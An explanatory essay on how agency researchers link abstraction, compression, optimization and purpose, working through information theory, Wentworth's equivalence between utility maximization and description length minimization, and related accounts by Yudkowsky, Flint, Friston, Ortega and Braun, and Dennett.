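# Abstraction, compression, optimization and purpose in theories of agency

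## The four notions and why they are discussed together

Researchers who study agency want to know what distinguishes things that pursue goals, such as a bacterium, a chess program or a person, from things that are only moved by outside forces. Their answers often involve abstraction, compression, optimization and purpose, usually together. John Wentworth, Ramana Kumar and Steve Petersen treat these notions as parts of one subject in *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* (July 2024). The three (an AI alignment researcher, a computer scientist and a philosopher) write that they regularly discuss the cluster of "agency, abstraction, optimization, compression, purpose, representation", and they published the dialogue as a snapshot of unfinished thinking. Wentworth had already discussed many of the same topics in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022),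 an interview on the podcast AXRP that covers agency in *E. coli* and in financial markets, abstraction, maximum entropy and the learning of human values.

None of them argues for grouping the four notions. The reason for doing so emerges when Kumar presses the other two on what, mechanically, makes something an optimizer or gives it a function. Evolution explains how hearts came to exist, but he wants to know what about a heart makes it a thing for pumping blood. He leaves open whether the answer lies in the arrangement of matter alone or must also involve an observer, a designer or somebody doing the explaining.

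A cat stalking a bird illustrates all four notions. The cat ends up near the bird from many starting positions, which looks like optimization. The stalking has a purpose, and it can fail. To stalk at all, the cat presumably tracks a few features of the bird and ignores the rest, which is a form of abstraction. A bystander who says the cat is after the bird compresses a very long list of muscle movements into a few words.

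### The notions in plain terms

An abstraction is a summary of something that keeps some information about it and drops the rest. "Two onions" on a shopping list keeps the kind of vegetable and the number, but drops the weight, the colour and which onions will be picked from the crate.

Compression means describing data in fewer bits by using its regularities. For example, a bus company can print "every ten minutes from 6 a.m. to midnight" instead of listing 109 departure times, and passengers can still work out every time from the phrase.

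Most of this literature uses "optimization" to mean steering a system from many starting points towards states that rank high on some ordering. For example, a person sorting a pack of cards reaches the same final order from any shuffle, and if someone knocks a few cards to the floor, the sorter picks them up and continues. Kumar defines an optimization process slightly differently in the dialogue, as one that produces or selects things according to some criterion. He adds that the products need not have goals or optimize anything themselves, and the sorted pack is an example of such a product.

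The purpose, or function, of a thing is what it is for, and a thing can fail to fulfil its purpose. A smoke alarm with a flat battery is still for detecting smoke. Having a purpose does not imply that the thing morally should fulfil it. Wentworth's example is the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus, which presumably has some function in getting the virus into cells, though nobody thinks it morally ought to succeed. The possibility of failure also explains why "representation" is on the list. Petersen points out that a brain can represent something wrongly, whereas it is hard to see how a bare causal correlation between brain and world could be mistaken.

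### Measuring descriptions in bits

The terms "short" and "long" have been informal so far. Information theory provides a unit for measuring length, and most of the formal proposals about agency use a few of its definitions.

Suppose a sender transmits outcomes as strings of 0s and 1s, and no string may be the beginning of another, so that the receiver can always tell where one ends. This rule limits how many strings can be short. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−length) over all the strings cannot exceed 1. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, treat this inequality as the basis of most of Shannon's theory and a large part of Kolmogorov's. If the sum is already 1, giving one outcome a shorter string requires giving some other outcome a longer one. Each code whose sum is exactly 1 also corresponds to a probability model, because its terms add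 up as probabilities do. Conversely, the best code for a model uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p, and this number is called the outcome's code length. An outcome of probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one of probability 1/8 takes 3. When code lengths are not whole numbers, the sender can encode many outcomes together to make the rounding loss per outcome as small as desired.

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) includes the example of a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The third column below gives his code. The last column gives a code for someone who has the probabilities backwards and expects D half the time.

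| Letter | Probability | Code for these probabilities | Code for the reversed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 111 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 110 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 10 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 0 |

A sender who didn't know the frequencies of the four letters would use 2 bits for each. Shannon's code uses ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits on average. No code can do better, because 1.75 bits is the entropy of the source. Entropy, H = Σ p log₂(1/p), is the smallest average code length achievable for outcomes drawn from a given distribution. The best code's average length equals the entropy here because every probability is a power of 1/2. In general, the best letter-by-letter code has an average length between the entropy and one bit above it.

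Sending the same letters with the backwards code takes an average of ½·3 + ¼·3 + ⅛·2 + ⅛·1 = 2.625 bits per letter. This is the cross-entropy, the average code length when outcomes come from one distribution and the code was built for another. The excess over the entropy, 2.625 − 1.75 = 0.875 bits, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. Swapping the distributions generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The backwards code averages more than the 2 bits needed when all four letters are treated as equally likely, as one should expect when a model confidently favors the wrong letters.

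The sender can remove the excess in two ways. The first is to change the code to suit the letters, as a statistician does. The second, which requires some control over the source, is to change the letters to suit the code. For example, if the source emitted only D, the backwards code would use just 1 bit per letter. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) bases its account of optimization on the second method.

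Entropy is a property of a source, not of any particular message. Grünwald and Vitányi observe that a source that can emit only two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however complex each message is. For single objects they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string and then halts. A million zeros have a very short program. So do the first million binary digits of π, which look random but need only a fixed program for computing π and about 30 bits to specify where to stop. Most strings have no such program. Fewer than about one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, and a long run of fair coin tosses almost surely has no description much shorter than itself.

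A string's shortest program is defined only relative to a language, called the reference machine. Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate this with LISP and Java. Putting a Java-to-LISP compiler written in LISP in front of a Java program produces a LISP program, and the reverse also works, so the two measures of complexity differ by at most a fixed number of bits for every string. This constant matters little for long strings but can dominate for short ones, because a programmer can design a language in which a chosen string has a one-bit program. If one account of a system is only a few bits shorter than another, changing the reference machine can reverse their order. Also, no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of an arbitrary string. One can keep finding shorter programs without being able to tell, in general, whether an even shorter one exists. In practice, people compare particular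 rival descriptions and treat the shortest possible one as an ideal.

The two theories are connected through the average Kolmogorov complexity of strings generated by a computable distribution. This average is at least the distribution's entropy and exceeds it by no more than about the length of a program for the distribution, so the two are nearly equal when the distribution is simple.

Two variations come up often. The first, conditional complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces the data when the machine is also given some other data, as when the listener already knows what a hammer is. The second, a two-part description, specifies a model and then encodes the data using that model, so that the first part captures the regularity and the second the noise. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model that makes the total shortest. Cosma Shalizi, in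 *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)*, calls the idea very appealing but is not altogether convinced by it, partly because somebody has to choose the coding scheme for the models, and partly because it is unclear that the method does much better in practice than other ways of penalizing complicated models. His first doubt also applies to any proposal to infer a purpose from the shortest description.

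The last tool, from decision theory, is the utility function, which ranks outcomes by assigning them numbers. An agent maximizes expected utility if it picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Suppose staying dry with free hands has utility 10, staying dry while carrying an umbrella 8, and getting soaked 0. With a 30 per cent chance of rain, taking the umbrella yields 8 and leaving it yields 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the agent takes it. Doubling every utility and adding 3 changes these values to 19 and 17 but leaves the choice the same. Because multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant never changes the choice, the numbers are meaningful only up to such changes. The usual defence of the rule goes back to a 1944 theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. As Wolfgang Schwarz summarizes it in *Is there a dynamic argument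 for expected utility maximisation?*, anyone who does not maximize expected utility has preferences that violate certain axioms.

### How the notions connect

With these tools the links between the four notions look like this.

| Link | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization to compression | A few end states are cheap to describe | A shuffled pack takes about 226 bits to specify; "in order" will do for a sorted one |
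| Abstraction to compression | A summary is shorter than the thing it summarizes | "Two onions" |
| Purpose to abstraction | Given a goal, some details make no difference and can go | A cook can ignore which onions; a botanist comparing specimens cannot |
| Purpose to compression | A goal can be the shortest account of behaviour | "The cat is after the bird" |

Each link holds only under certain conditions. For example, sorting a pack of cards shortens its description only if the code already reserves a short string for the sorted order, or if the language can express that order briefly. A code that treats all 52 factorial orders alike uses 226 bits for each of them, including the sorted one.

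The table also uses "compression" in several senses. The bus timetable is lossless because the passenger can recover every departure from it, while the shopping list is lossy because the weight of the onions can't be recovered. Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are measures of lossless description, and Grünwald and Vitányi build further theory on both to handle lossy description. Abstraction is nearly always lossy, so a result about entropy does not automatically apply to it.

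What gets compressed varies as well. Sorting cards changes the state of the world but not the code, whereas shrinking a computer file changes the code but not the contents. When the bystander sums up the cat's movements, only the bystander's description gets shorter, and the cat's behavior doesn't change. If the cat's brain holds a model of how birds behave that is much smaller than a record of every bird it has ever seen, the compression is inside the agent, whether or not anybody is watching.

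Writers in this field sometimes shift between these senses within an argument. When a thermostat holds a room near 20 °C, the temperature can be described briefly, and an observer can predict it well from the dial setting. Concluding from these facts that the thermostat contains a compressed model of the room requires a further premise.

The main positions differ over which of the links they treat as fundamental. Wentworth holds that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the number of bits needed to describe the world under a fixed model. In the dialogue, he proposes that a thing has a purpose when describing it as optimized for that purpose saves a great many bits. On a goal-relative view of abstraction, the right summary is the one that keeps what matters to the decision at hand. Work on natural latents aims instead to find abstractions that different observers must share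 because the world's structure fixes them. Natural latents are variables that make the parts of a system independent of one another and can be determined from each part alone. In Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, a good description is organized so that one can answer each set of questions by looking up only a little of it. Some theorists maintain that an agent competent at enough goals must contain a model of its world, while others maintain that suitable rules of behaviour can be enough without one. Kumar thinks that having a function is a fact about the thing that has it, whereas Daniel Dennett, as Petersen reads him, thinks that there are no deep facts about purpose, only descriptions that are more or less apt.

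## Optimization as making the world cheap to describe

Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are, has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, according to *Defining optimization*, a summary of the field's open problems. Researchers mostly feel that they know one when they see it. Wentworth's definition connects optimization to compression most directly. Under it, optimizing means shortening the description of the world under a fixed code. He presented it as a formal version of an idea already in two earlier definitions, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Alex Flint, both of which help clarify what his own definition measures.

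### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures optimization by the smallness of the target that a process hits. He needs a preference ordering over outcomes and a way of sizing up sets of outcomes, which for a finite set can be plain counting. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, divides by the number of possible outcomes, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm:

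optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Reaching the second best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable even when good outcomes are very rare. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

Probabilities can replace the count. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nobody acts. If a room would be tidy with probability 1/2048 without a cleaning robot, and the robot tidies it, the robot scores 11 bits. This fits Yudkowsky's own description of the number as the surprise of someone who assumed that nothing was optimizing.

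It can be hard to say what would have happened without the optimizer. A passenger who trusts her driver expects to reach the airport whichever way he turns at the next junction. To get a baseline, she has to remove his competence from her picture of the world, keep everything else, and imagine him turning at random. She can do that only if she already knows what to remove, so the measure works better for assessing a suspected optimizer than for finding one.

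The measure also doesn't account for how the process reached its outcome. A reader of Yudkowsky's post compared climbing the only hill in a landscape with finding the highest of many peaks. If the two landscapes are equally large, both climbers get the same score, though the second seems to have done the harder task. Yudkowsky answered that he was only adding up a measure over outcomes, and that the reader's question was about effort. Effort depends on the method of search, and a problem that is hard for one mind may be trivial for another.

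### Returning to course after a disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines optimization without separating the optimizer from what it acts on. He considers a closed physical system that contains both. The system optimizes if it tends to evolve from a broad set of configurations, the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller target set, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way.

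Flint's simplest example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly moves x downhill on the function (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct the error and the program still prints 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if its data were changed this way. The program can't recover from every change, and Flint expects every basin of attraction to have such limits. Overwriting the guess with −1 sends the program to −1.414, and overwriting it with 100 makes the steps grow without limit.

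A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak example of an optimizing system. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it. Flint concludes that optimization comes in degrees. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

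Flint's definition requires recovery, which resolves a puzzle Daniel Filan had raised about bottle caps. A cap keeps water molecules in a small part of the space they might occupy, so a definition based only on the size of the final set may count the cap as an optimizer. Flint's definition excludes it because the molecules start inside the bottle, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and because a molecule placed outside shows no tendency to return.

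Flint asks two further questions about any optimizing system. The first is whether it divides into an engine that optimizes and an object that is optimized. A robot moving a vase divides this way, but a growing tree does not, because no part of it optimizes the rest. The second is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells may redirect the robot, but redirecting the tree would require editing the DNA in all of its cells.

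Flint's definition requires neither a preference ordering nor an account of what would have happened without the optimizer. However, a configuration is either in his target set or outside it, while most goals can be met to different degrees. Wentworth's version can represent those degrees.

### From a utility function to a code

Flint also uses the example of a building site, which Wentworth adopts. If a code assigns short strings to states with a house on the site and long strings to states with piles of lumber, then building the house reduces the number of bits needed to describe the site.

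Wentworth shows that every utility function corresponds to such a code. Let p be the distribution over states that an agent's action produces, and let u(x) be the utility of state x. Assume for now that there are finitely many states. To get probabilities from utilities, multiply u by some positive number α, exponentiate, and divide by the total:

q(x) = exp(αu(x)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(αu(x)) over all states.

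Every q(x) is positive and they sum to 1, so q is a probability distribution. This is the target distribution, and it gives better states higher probabilities. The rest of the derivation uses 2^(αu(x)) instead of exp(αu(x)), which changes only the units of α and keeps the results in bits.

The best code for q spends −log₂ q(x) bits on state x, which works out as

code length of x = log₂ Z − αu(x).

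Each extra unit of utility takes α bits off the description. Averaging over the states that the action actually produces gives the cross-entropy:

average code length = log₂ Z − α × (expected utility under p).

Because log₂ Z is the same for every action, ranking actions from highest to lowest expected utility gives exactly the same order as ranking them from shortest to longest average description. The conversion also works exactly in reverse, since log₂ q(x) can serve as a utility function for any q that gives every state a nonzero probability.

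In Wentworth's formal definition, an optimizer takes the values of some adjustable features of the world and returns new ones that lower the average code length, unless it was already as low as possible. The definition adds that it should do this from many starting values, a condition that resembles Flint's basin. The optimizer doesn't have to be a distinct part of the world, because a system changing over time can satisfy the definition by itself. Both p and q belong to whoever is describing the situation, and whether an optimizer needs a model of its own is a separate question.

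The last step is to split the average code length into the two parts introduced earlier:

cross-entropy = entropy of p + KL divergence of p from q.

On this basis, Wentworth says that an expected utility maximizer makes the world more predictable and makes it look like the target distribution. If the entropy cannot change, the maximizer can do only the second.

### A world with four states

Suppose the world has four states with utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, and α = 1. The target weights are then 1, 2, 4 and 8, which sum to 15. The code uses 3.907 bits for the worst state, 2.907 and 1.907 for the middle two, and 0.907 for the best. The table compares four distributions over these states.

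| Outcome | Expected utility | Entropy | KL divergence from target | Average code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states equally likely | 1.5 | 2 | 0.407 | 2.407 |
| Exactly the target distribution | 2.267 | 1.640 | 0 | 1.640 |
| Always the best state | 3 | 0 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| Always the worst state | 0 | 0 | 3.907 | 3.907 |

An agent that moves the world from "all states equally likely" to "always the best state" shortens the world's expected description by 1.5 bits, which equals the agent's gain in expected utility. Entropy falls by 2 bits, while the KL divergence from the target rises by 0.5 bits, from 0.407 to 0.907. Measured by KL divergence alone, the world is less like the target even though the agent has done everything it wanted.

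An agent that took "look like the target" literally would stop at the second row. It would leave the world in the worst state one time in fifteen, which an expected utility maximizer would avoid if it could. In general, minimizing the KL divergence alone is equivalent to maximizing the entropy of the outcomes plus α times expected utility, so the agent would behave as though it also valued variety. Predictability alone is not enough either, since a world stuck in its worst state (the bottom row) has zero entropy but the longest description.

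The slogan is exact, then, only when entropy stays fixed. Physics gives one reason to hold it fixed. Yudkowsky imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that decides whether the world is saved. Forcing it into the safe position removes one bit of entropy from the switch, and by the second law of thermodynamics that bit must go elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. People care about the switch, not the photon, so things improve by their standards even though total entropy has not fallen.

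Wentworth uses a mathematical device for the same purpose. Suppose an agent can let either a coin flip or a die roll determine some variable. The device changes the model so that the coin is always flipped, the die is always rolled, and the description of the world includes both results. The agent then chooses only which result to copy into the variable, so the total entropy is the same either way. The new target distribution makes all results of the coin and the die equally likely, so they don't affect the agent's preferences.

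Applied to the four states, the device adds a wheel with four equally likely positions, which spins whatever the agent does. If the agent does nothing, the state of the world copies the wheel. If it acts, the state is the best one, wherever the wheel stops. The state and the wheel together have 2 bits of entropy in both cases, and the wheel adds 2 bits to every code length. The average code length is now 4.407 bits if the agent does nothing (2 of entropy and 2.407 of KL divergence) and 2.907 bits if it acts (2 of entropy and 0.907 of KL divergence). Acting still shortens the description by 1.5 bits on average, all of which comes from the fall in KL divergence.

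The enlarged target changes the meaning of the slogan "making the world look like the target". In that target, the state does not depend on the wheel. When the agent does nothing, the state copies the wheel exactly, and that dependence accounts for 2 of the 2.407 bits of divergence. Making the world look like the target therefore now includes keeping chance from influencing the state. This is a reasonable description of control, but it involves much more than making the agent's results resemble a list of preferred states.

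### Whether the saving is an amount of optimization

The reduction in bits can't be used to compare how much different agents optimize, because the choice of α is free. Doubling α to 2 leaves the preferences unchanged but changes the four target weights to 1, 4, 16 and 64, out of 85. The uniform outcome now takes 3.409 bits to describe and the best state takes 0.409, so the same action shortens the description by 3 bits instead of 1.5.

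The KL divergence can even rise or fall as the agent succeeds, depending on α. It rises when α = 1, but falls from 1.409 to 0.409 when α = 2. The switch happens at α = 4/3, which doesn't correspond to anything in the agent's preferences. As α grows, the target concentrates on the best state, so making the world match the target becomes the same as reaching that state.

Yudkowsky's measure gives 2 bits for the best of four states at any α, because it uses only the ordering of the states. mattmacdermott concludes that in Wentworth's version, the extra bits one action saves over another are just its extra expected utility, in arbitrarily chosen units. That seems right. With α fixed, we can compare the bits saved by two of an agent's actions, but we could also compare their expected utilities directly. Comparing the savings of two different agents is meaningful only if we can justify a common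 scale for their utilities.

α does have a meaning when an agent picks better options more often but doesn't always pick the best, because its rate of mistakes reveals the scale on which it distinguishes between outcomes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) uses a related idea to measure goal-directedness relative to a known utility function or a set of candidates, adapting a maximum-entropy framework from research on inferring goals from behaviour. An agent that simply maximizes makes no mistakes from which to infer α, so α stays arbitrary.

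Yudkowsky's measure avoids the problem of scale by ignoring how much better one outcome is than another. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, an action that guarantees the middle one has expected utility 3 and scores 0.585 bits. A gamble that yields the best or the worst with equal chances has expected utility 2 but scores 0.792 bits on average. The measure also gives credit for luck. Even with no optimization, picking at random among four states ranked from worst to best scores 0.854 bits on average.

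Combining the strengths of the two measures has proved difficult. mattmacdermott bases a measure on the fraction of default expected utility, counted upwards from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Shifting or rescaling the utilities doesn't change this fraction, but the worst outcome affects it too much. In the four-state world, the best state scores 1 bit, but adding an impossible state with utility −97 raises its score to 1.98 bits.

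Suppose a measure compares the results of an action with a default and averages over outcomes, as entropy averages over code lengths. Suppose also that it ignores the arbitrary scale and zero of the utility function, rises whenever expected utility rises, and equals zero when expected utility stays the same. To average over outcomes, it must assign a score to each one, and since it ranks every gamble as expected utility does, those scores must be the utilities, apart from a shift and a positive multiplier. These conditions leave only the gain in expected utility divided by some unit, such as the gap in utility between the best state and the worst. That is a sensible measure but hardly a new one, and in the example it equals one half at every α.

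### Objections to the equivalence

Readers of Wentworth's post raised several objections, and the replies do not all succeed.

One reader imagined a world with 2^100 possible states, of which somebody hates a random quarter and likes the rest equally. Restricting the world to the liked states shortens its description by 0.415 bits, from 100 to 99.585. The reader thought the post's title was misleading because satisfying this person might matter enormously and still involve almost no compression. A defender replied that the small number is correct, because three quarters of all states is a huge target and hitting it requires little optimization. Differences in utility are large or small only relative to other differences in the same utility function, whereas bits provide an independent standard.

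Both sides of that exchange mix up two measures. The 0.415 figure comes from counting states, as Yudkowsky does, and the defence is a good one for his measure. Wentworth's definition uses a single code throughout. If hated states have utility 0 and liked states 1, expected utility rises from 0.75 to 1 and the saving is α/4 bits. The saving is a quarter of a bit when α = 1 and 25 bits when α = 100, so it no longer provides an independent standard.

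The same reader also argued that how far an action shrinks the set of possible states has little to do with how much effort it takes. Typing 100 digits of one's choice picks out one possibility in 10^100, or about 332 bits. Raising one's net worth to a trillion dollars is much harder, but if it could have been any whole number of dollars up to that, the result picks out only one possibility in about 10^12, or 40 bits. In another of the reader's examples, ten heavy rocks sit in a wall of 100 cubbyholes, and one person wants them in the bottom row while another wants them in the top row. If the rocks are interchangeable, each goal selects one arrangement out of about 17 trillion, or 44 bits, but lifting the rocks to the top takes more work.

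The defender answered that the example leaves out most of the world. Energy matters because people have a limited amount. Lifting the rocks uses energy that might have shortened the description of something else, and a full accounting would include that loss. The reader was not satisfied. Turning one enormous stone die to a chosen face can take about as much energy as turning a thousand small dice, but the single die shrinks the possibilities by 2.6 bits and the thousand dice by 2,585. The reply shows how to include the loss in the calculation, by writing down a utility function for everything else the energy could do, but not that bits measure effort. Yudkowsky had already given up that claim for his own measure.

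A more technical objection is that utility may have no upper limit. Code lengths can't fall below zero, so a world with a code seems to need a best state, but someone who wants paperclips may always want one more. In the discussion, Wentworth replied that the problem disappears when there are finitely many states, and that one can approach the infinite case through a series of finite ones. Let the world hold at most n paperclips, each worth one unit of utility, with α = 1. A state with k paperclips then takes about n + 1 − k bits to describe. As n grows, every code length goes to infinity, but a state with two more paperclips than another always takes two fewer bits. One can drop the infinite part and keep the differences, as information theorists do with real numbers, which would take infinitely many bits to write out exactly.

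That keeps the comparison between actions valid when the relevant averages are finite, but the description lengths still can't come from an actual code. Only finitely many strings are shorter than any given string, so no code can assign ever shorter strings to an endless series of ever better states. For goals like these, "description length" is a way of talking about differences in utility.

Another reader asked about somebody who wants complicated things, such as a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible, since each hole seems to make the wall harder to describe. The answer was to choose a code that gives smooth walls even longer descriptions. For example, if a wall has 100 places for a hole and somebody wants exactly 50 holes, about 10^29 walls will do. A code that treats those walls alike must use at least 96 bits for each, and more than that for a blank wall. Under Kolmogorov complexity,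 by contrast, a blank wall is about as simple as a wall can be. So an optimized world must have a short description under a code built from the preferences, but it need not be simple or orderly in the everyday sense.

### Friston, and Ortega and Braun

Wentworth guessed that Karl Friston, a neuroscientist, had probably said much of this before, and a commenter confirmed that the overlap is close. In Friston's active inference framework, agents reduce the mismatch between their internal representations and their sensory input by perceiving and acting. An agent scores each policy partly by the expected log-probability of the policy's outcomes under a distribution of preferred outcomes. This expected log-probability is the negative of the cross-entropy in Wentworth's derivation. Friston often builds the preferred distribution as Wentworth does, by exponentiating utilities and dividing by the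 total.

Unlike Wentworth, Friston adds a second term for the information the agent expects to gain, so his agents may prefer an informative action over one with slightly better expected outcomes. A plain expected utility maximizer values information only because it allows better choices later. Friston's preferred distribution is also part of a theory of what happens inside the agent, whereas Wentworth's target can be just part of a mathematical description of the agent's behavior.

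The four-state table helps explain why creatures that minimize surprise do not sit in a dark room where nothing happens, a standard puzzle for frameworks of this kind. A dark room has low entropy, but if the preferred distribution gives dark rooms a low probability, they take many bits to describe under it, as the worst of the four states does. This answer works only because the distribution expresses preferences. If an agent in the dark room adjusted the distribution to fit whatever it saw, it would eventually need few bits to describe the room.

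Ortega and Braun, in *A conversion between utility and information*, arrive at the logarithm from the opposite direction, starting with probabilities and asking what a reward could be. They require rewards to be real numbers, to be higher for more probable events, and to add up, so that the reward of coffee and a croissant equals the reward of coffee plus the reward of a croissant given that one has had coffee. They prove that only a positive multiple of the logarithm of the probability satisfies all three conditions.

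They also convert desirabilities to probabilities, using the same multiplier α and normalizing constant as Wentworth, and they call 1/α a temperature, by analogy with physics. A high temperature flattens the distribution and a low one concentrates it on the best outcomes. Their theorem requires desirabilities to have an upper limit, which rules out the endless paperclips. If there are infinitely many outcomes, the sum in the normalizing constant must also be finite, which an upper limit doesn't guarantee. For example, if infinitely many outcomes are equally good, the sum is infinite and no such distribution exists.

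The argument depends mostly on the condition that more probable means more desirable, which is open to doubt. Ortega and Braun motivate it by treating a system's tendencies as a sign of its preferences. In their model of an agent interacting with an environment, a single distribution covers both the agent's actions and the observations it predicts. The agent's expected reward falls by the KL divergence between the environment's actual behaviour and the agent's predictions, so the agent does better as it learns. In their example, an agent watches a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and its average reward settles at minus the coin's entropy, about −0.47 bits per toss. But the model cannot represent an agent that hopes for tails while correctly expecting heads. Wentworth can represent this agent's disappointment because he keeps the target separate from the model of what will happen.

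Log-probability also stops behaving like utility when it is applied to sets of outcomes. In the four-state world, the event "one of the two best states" has probability 12/15 and a reward of −0.32 bits, which is higher than the −0.91 bits of the best state alone. No sensible utility function ranks an uncertain outcome that could be either the best or the second-best state above a guarantee of the best. The equivalence holds for averages over complete states of the world, but not for arbitrary events.

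### What the equivalence adds

The equivalence adds nothing to expected utility theory as a claim about behaviour. Each utility function gives a target distribution, and maximizing expected utility always selects the same action as minimizing expected description length under the matching code, so no observation could support one account over the other. Someone who learns that an agent compresses the world under some code learns only that it maximizes some utility function.

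The change of notation is still useful because it separates how uncertain the results are from where they lie, while expected utility combines the two. This lets us ask what happens when the total uncertainty cannot fall, which connects decision theory with thermodynamics. The usual arguments for expected utility assume some resource, such as money, that an agent should never waste. Wentworth hoped for theorems in which negentropy, the amount by which entropy falls short of its maximum, takes the place of money. Such theorems would make the equivalence more than a translation, but his post proposes them without proving any.

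## Purpose as the shortest description of what a system does

The code in Wentworth's account of optimization comes from preferences that somebody has already written down, but usually nobody has written any down. A biologist watching a bacterium, or an engineer inspecting a trained neural network, has only the system and its behaviour, and wants to know whether it has a goal and, if so, which one. Several researchers try to answer this by comparing descriptions, and say that a system has a purpose if mentioning the purpose makes the system much shorter to describe. The idea owes most to the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

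### Dennett's stances and real patterns

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, you work from the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. In the design stance, you assume the thing will do what its designer built it to do, as when you set an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, you treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what such an agent would believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. If you throw a brick at a man, you can predict at once from the intentional stance that he will duck. Nobody could make that prediction by tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals from his eyes to his muscles.

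Philosophers disagreed about whether the beliefs and desires that people find this way are real or only useful fictions. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) approached the question through a simpler case, six frames of 900 dots each. A program made each frame by drawing five black bars on a white background and then adding random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A fairly clean frame takes far fewer, because the sender can describe the bars and then list the few dots that don't fit. In the noisiest frame, the list of exceptions is so long that describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anybody finds that description.

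A pattern can tolerate more noise if the sender encodes the exceptions efficiently. Suppose a quarter of the dots are wrong. Listing those 225 dots by position, at nearly 10 bits each, takes about 2,200 bits, far more than the 900 needed to send the whole frame. But a code based on each dot's one-in-four chance of being wrong needs only about 730 bits, plus a few for the bars, so the bars are still real by Dennett's definition.

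His next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one fixed rule. In principle, somebody could build a chess-playing computer on a grid of roughly ten trillion cells. An onlooker who recognized it as a chess player could predict its next move by thinking about chess, without working out the state of every cell through a few hundred thousand steps.

Describing the system by its goal saves the onlooker effort, but not bits. The starting configuration and the rule already determine every later state exactly, so adding "it is trying to win" can't shorten an exact description of what follows. The goal helps someone who lacks some of the details or the time to use them. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) also questions Dennett's reading of high-level models as compressed records of fine-grained behaviour, arguing that the practice of data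 scientists complicates it.

### Descriptions that contain an argmax

Many things without a purpose have short descriptions, a point Petersen raised in the *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*. A rock's internal regularity may be what marks it off from its surroundings as a single thing, but that doesn't show that anything optimized the rock.

Wentworth replied that what matters is the form of the shortest program. Sometimes the shortest program that generates some data looks like this:

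argmax over x of objective(x), subject to constraints(x)

An "argmax" program outputs the option that scores highest on some objective. If such a program can describe the data in many fewer bits than programs of other forms, Wentworth calls the data well modelled as having been optimized for that objective.

Petersen tested the idea by imagining that he spent decades collecting pieces of driftwood from around the world that fit together into a sphere with almost no gaps. Wentworth thinks the pieces had no such purpose while they lay scattered, but that the collected pile as a whole, rather than any single piece, has the purpose of fitting together. If the same pile washed ashore by chance, it would have the same purpose, because it would be just as well described as the work of someone choosing pieces that fit. If the pieces then drift apart, the argmax saves fewer and fewer bits until the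 arrangement looks like chance. Wentworth also states this in terms of likelihood, and the two versions match because each bit saved doubles the odds in favour of the optimization model.

Wentworth acknowledges that it is a nontrivial claim that the argmax program is the shortest one for the pile. A rival program might start with a solid sphere and cut it up. The pieces of a broken window also fit together perfectly, and their shortest description involves a pane and some cracks but no objective. The same problem affects his jigsaw example, where he guesses that many kinds of alien minds would see the pieces as "supposed to" fit together. Manufacturers make jigsaws by cutting up a board, so describing the fit alone may not require an argmax. The interlocking tabs are better evidence of purpose, because cracks don't normally produce them.

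When asked for a system that is very likely best compressed as a product of optimization, Wentworth chose the weights of a neural network trained to play Go. Instead of listing the weights, a sender could specify the network's architecture and what it was trained to do, then encode the remaining randomness. It is hard to estimate how much shorter this makes the message, because replaying the training exactly requires the random starting weights, which take about as many bits to list as the finished ones. The message gets shorter only to the extent that training leads many different starting points to similar networks, which resembles the convergence in Flint's definition of optimization.

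Petersen also objects that the rock compresses very well given the laws of physics and the conditions in which it formed, and that everything else plausibly does too. Physicists can even write the laws of motion as the optimization of a quantity called action, so every falling stone might seem to have a purpose. Wentworth answers by taking the physics as known and asking how many more bits another argmax saves. Physics doesn't determine the initial conditions, so an objective may still help describe them. He adds that real products are rarely perfect, so perhaps the program should pick from among the better options rather than only the best.

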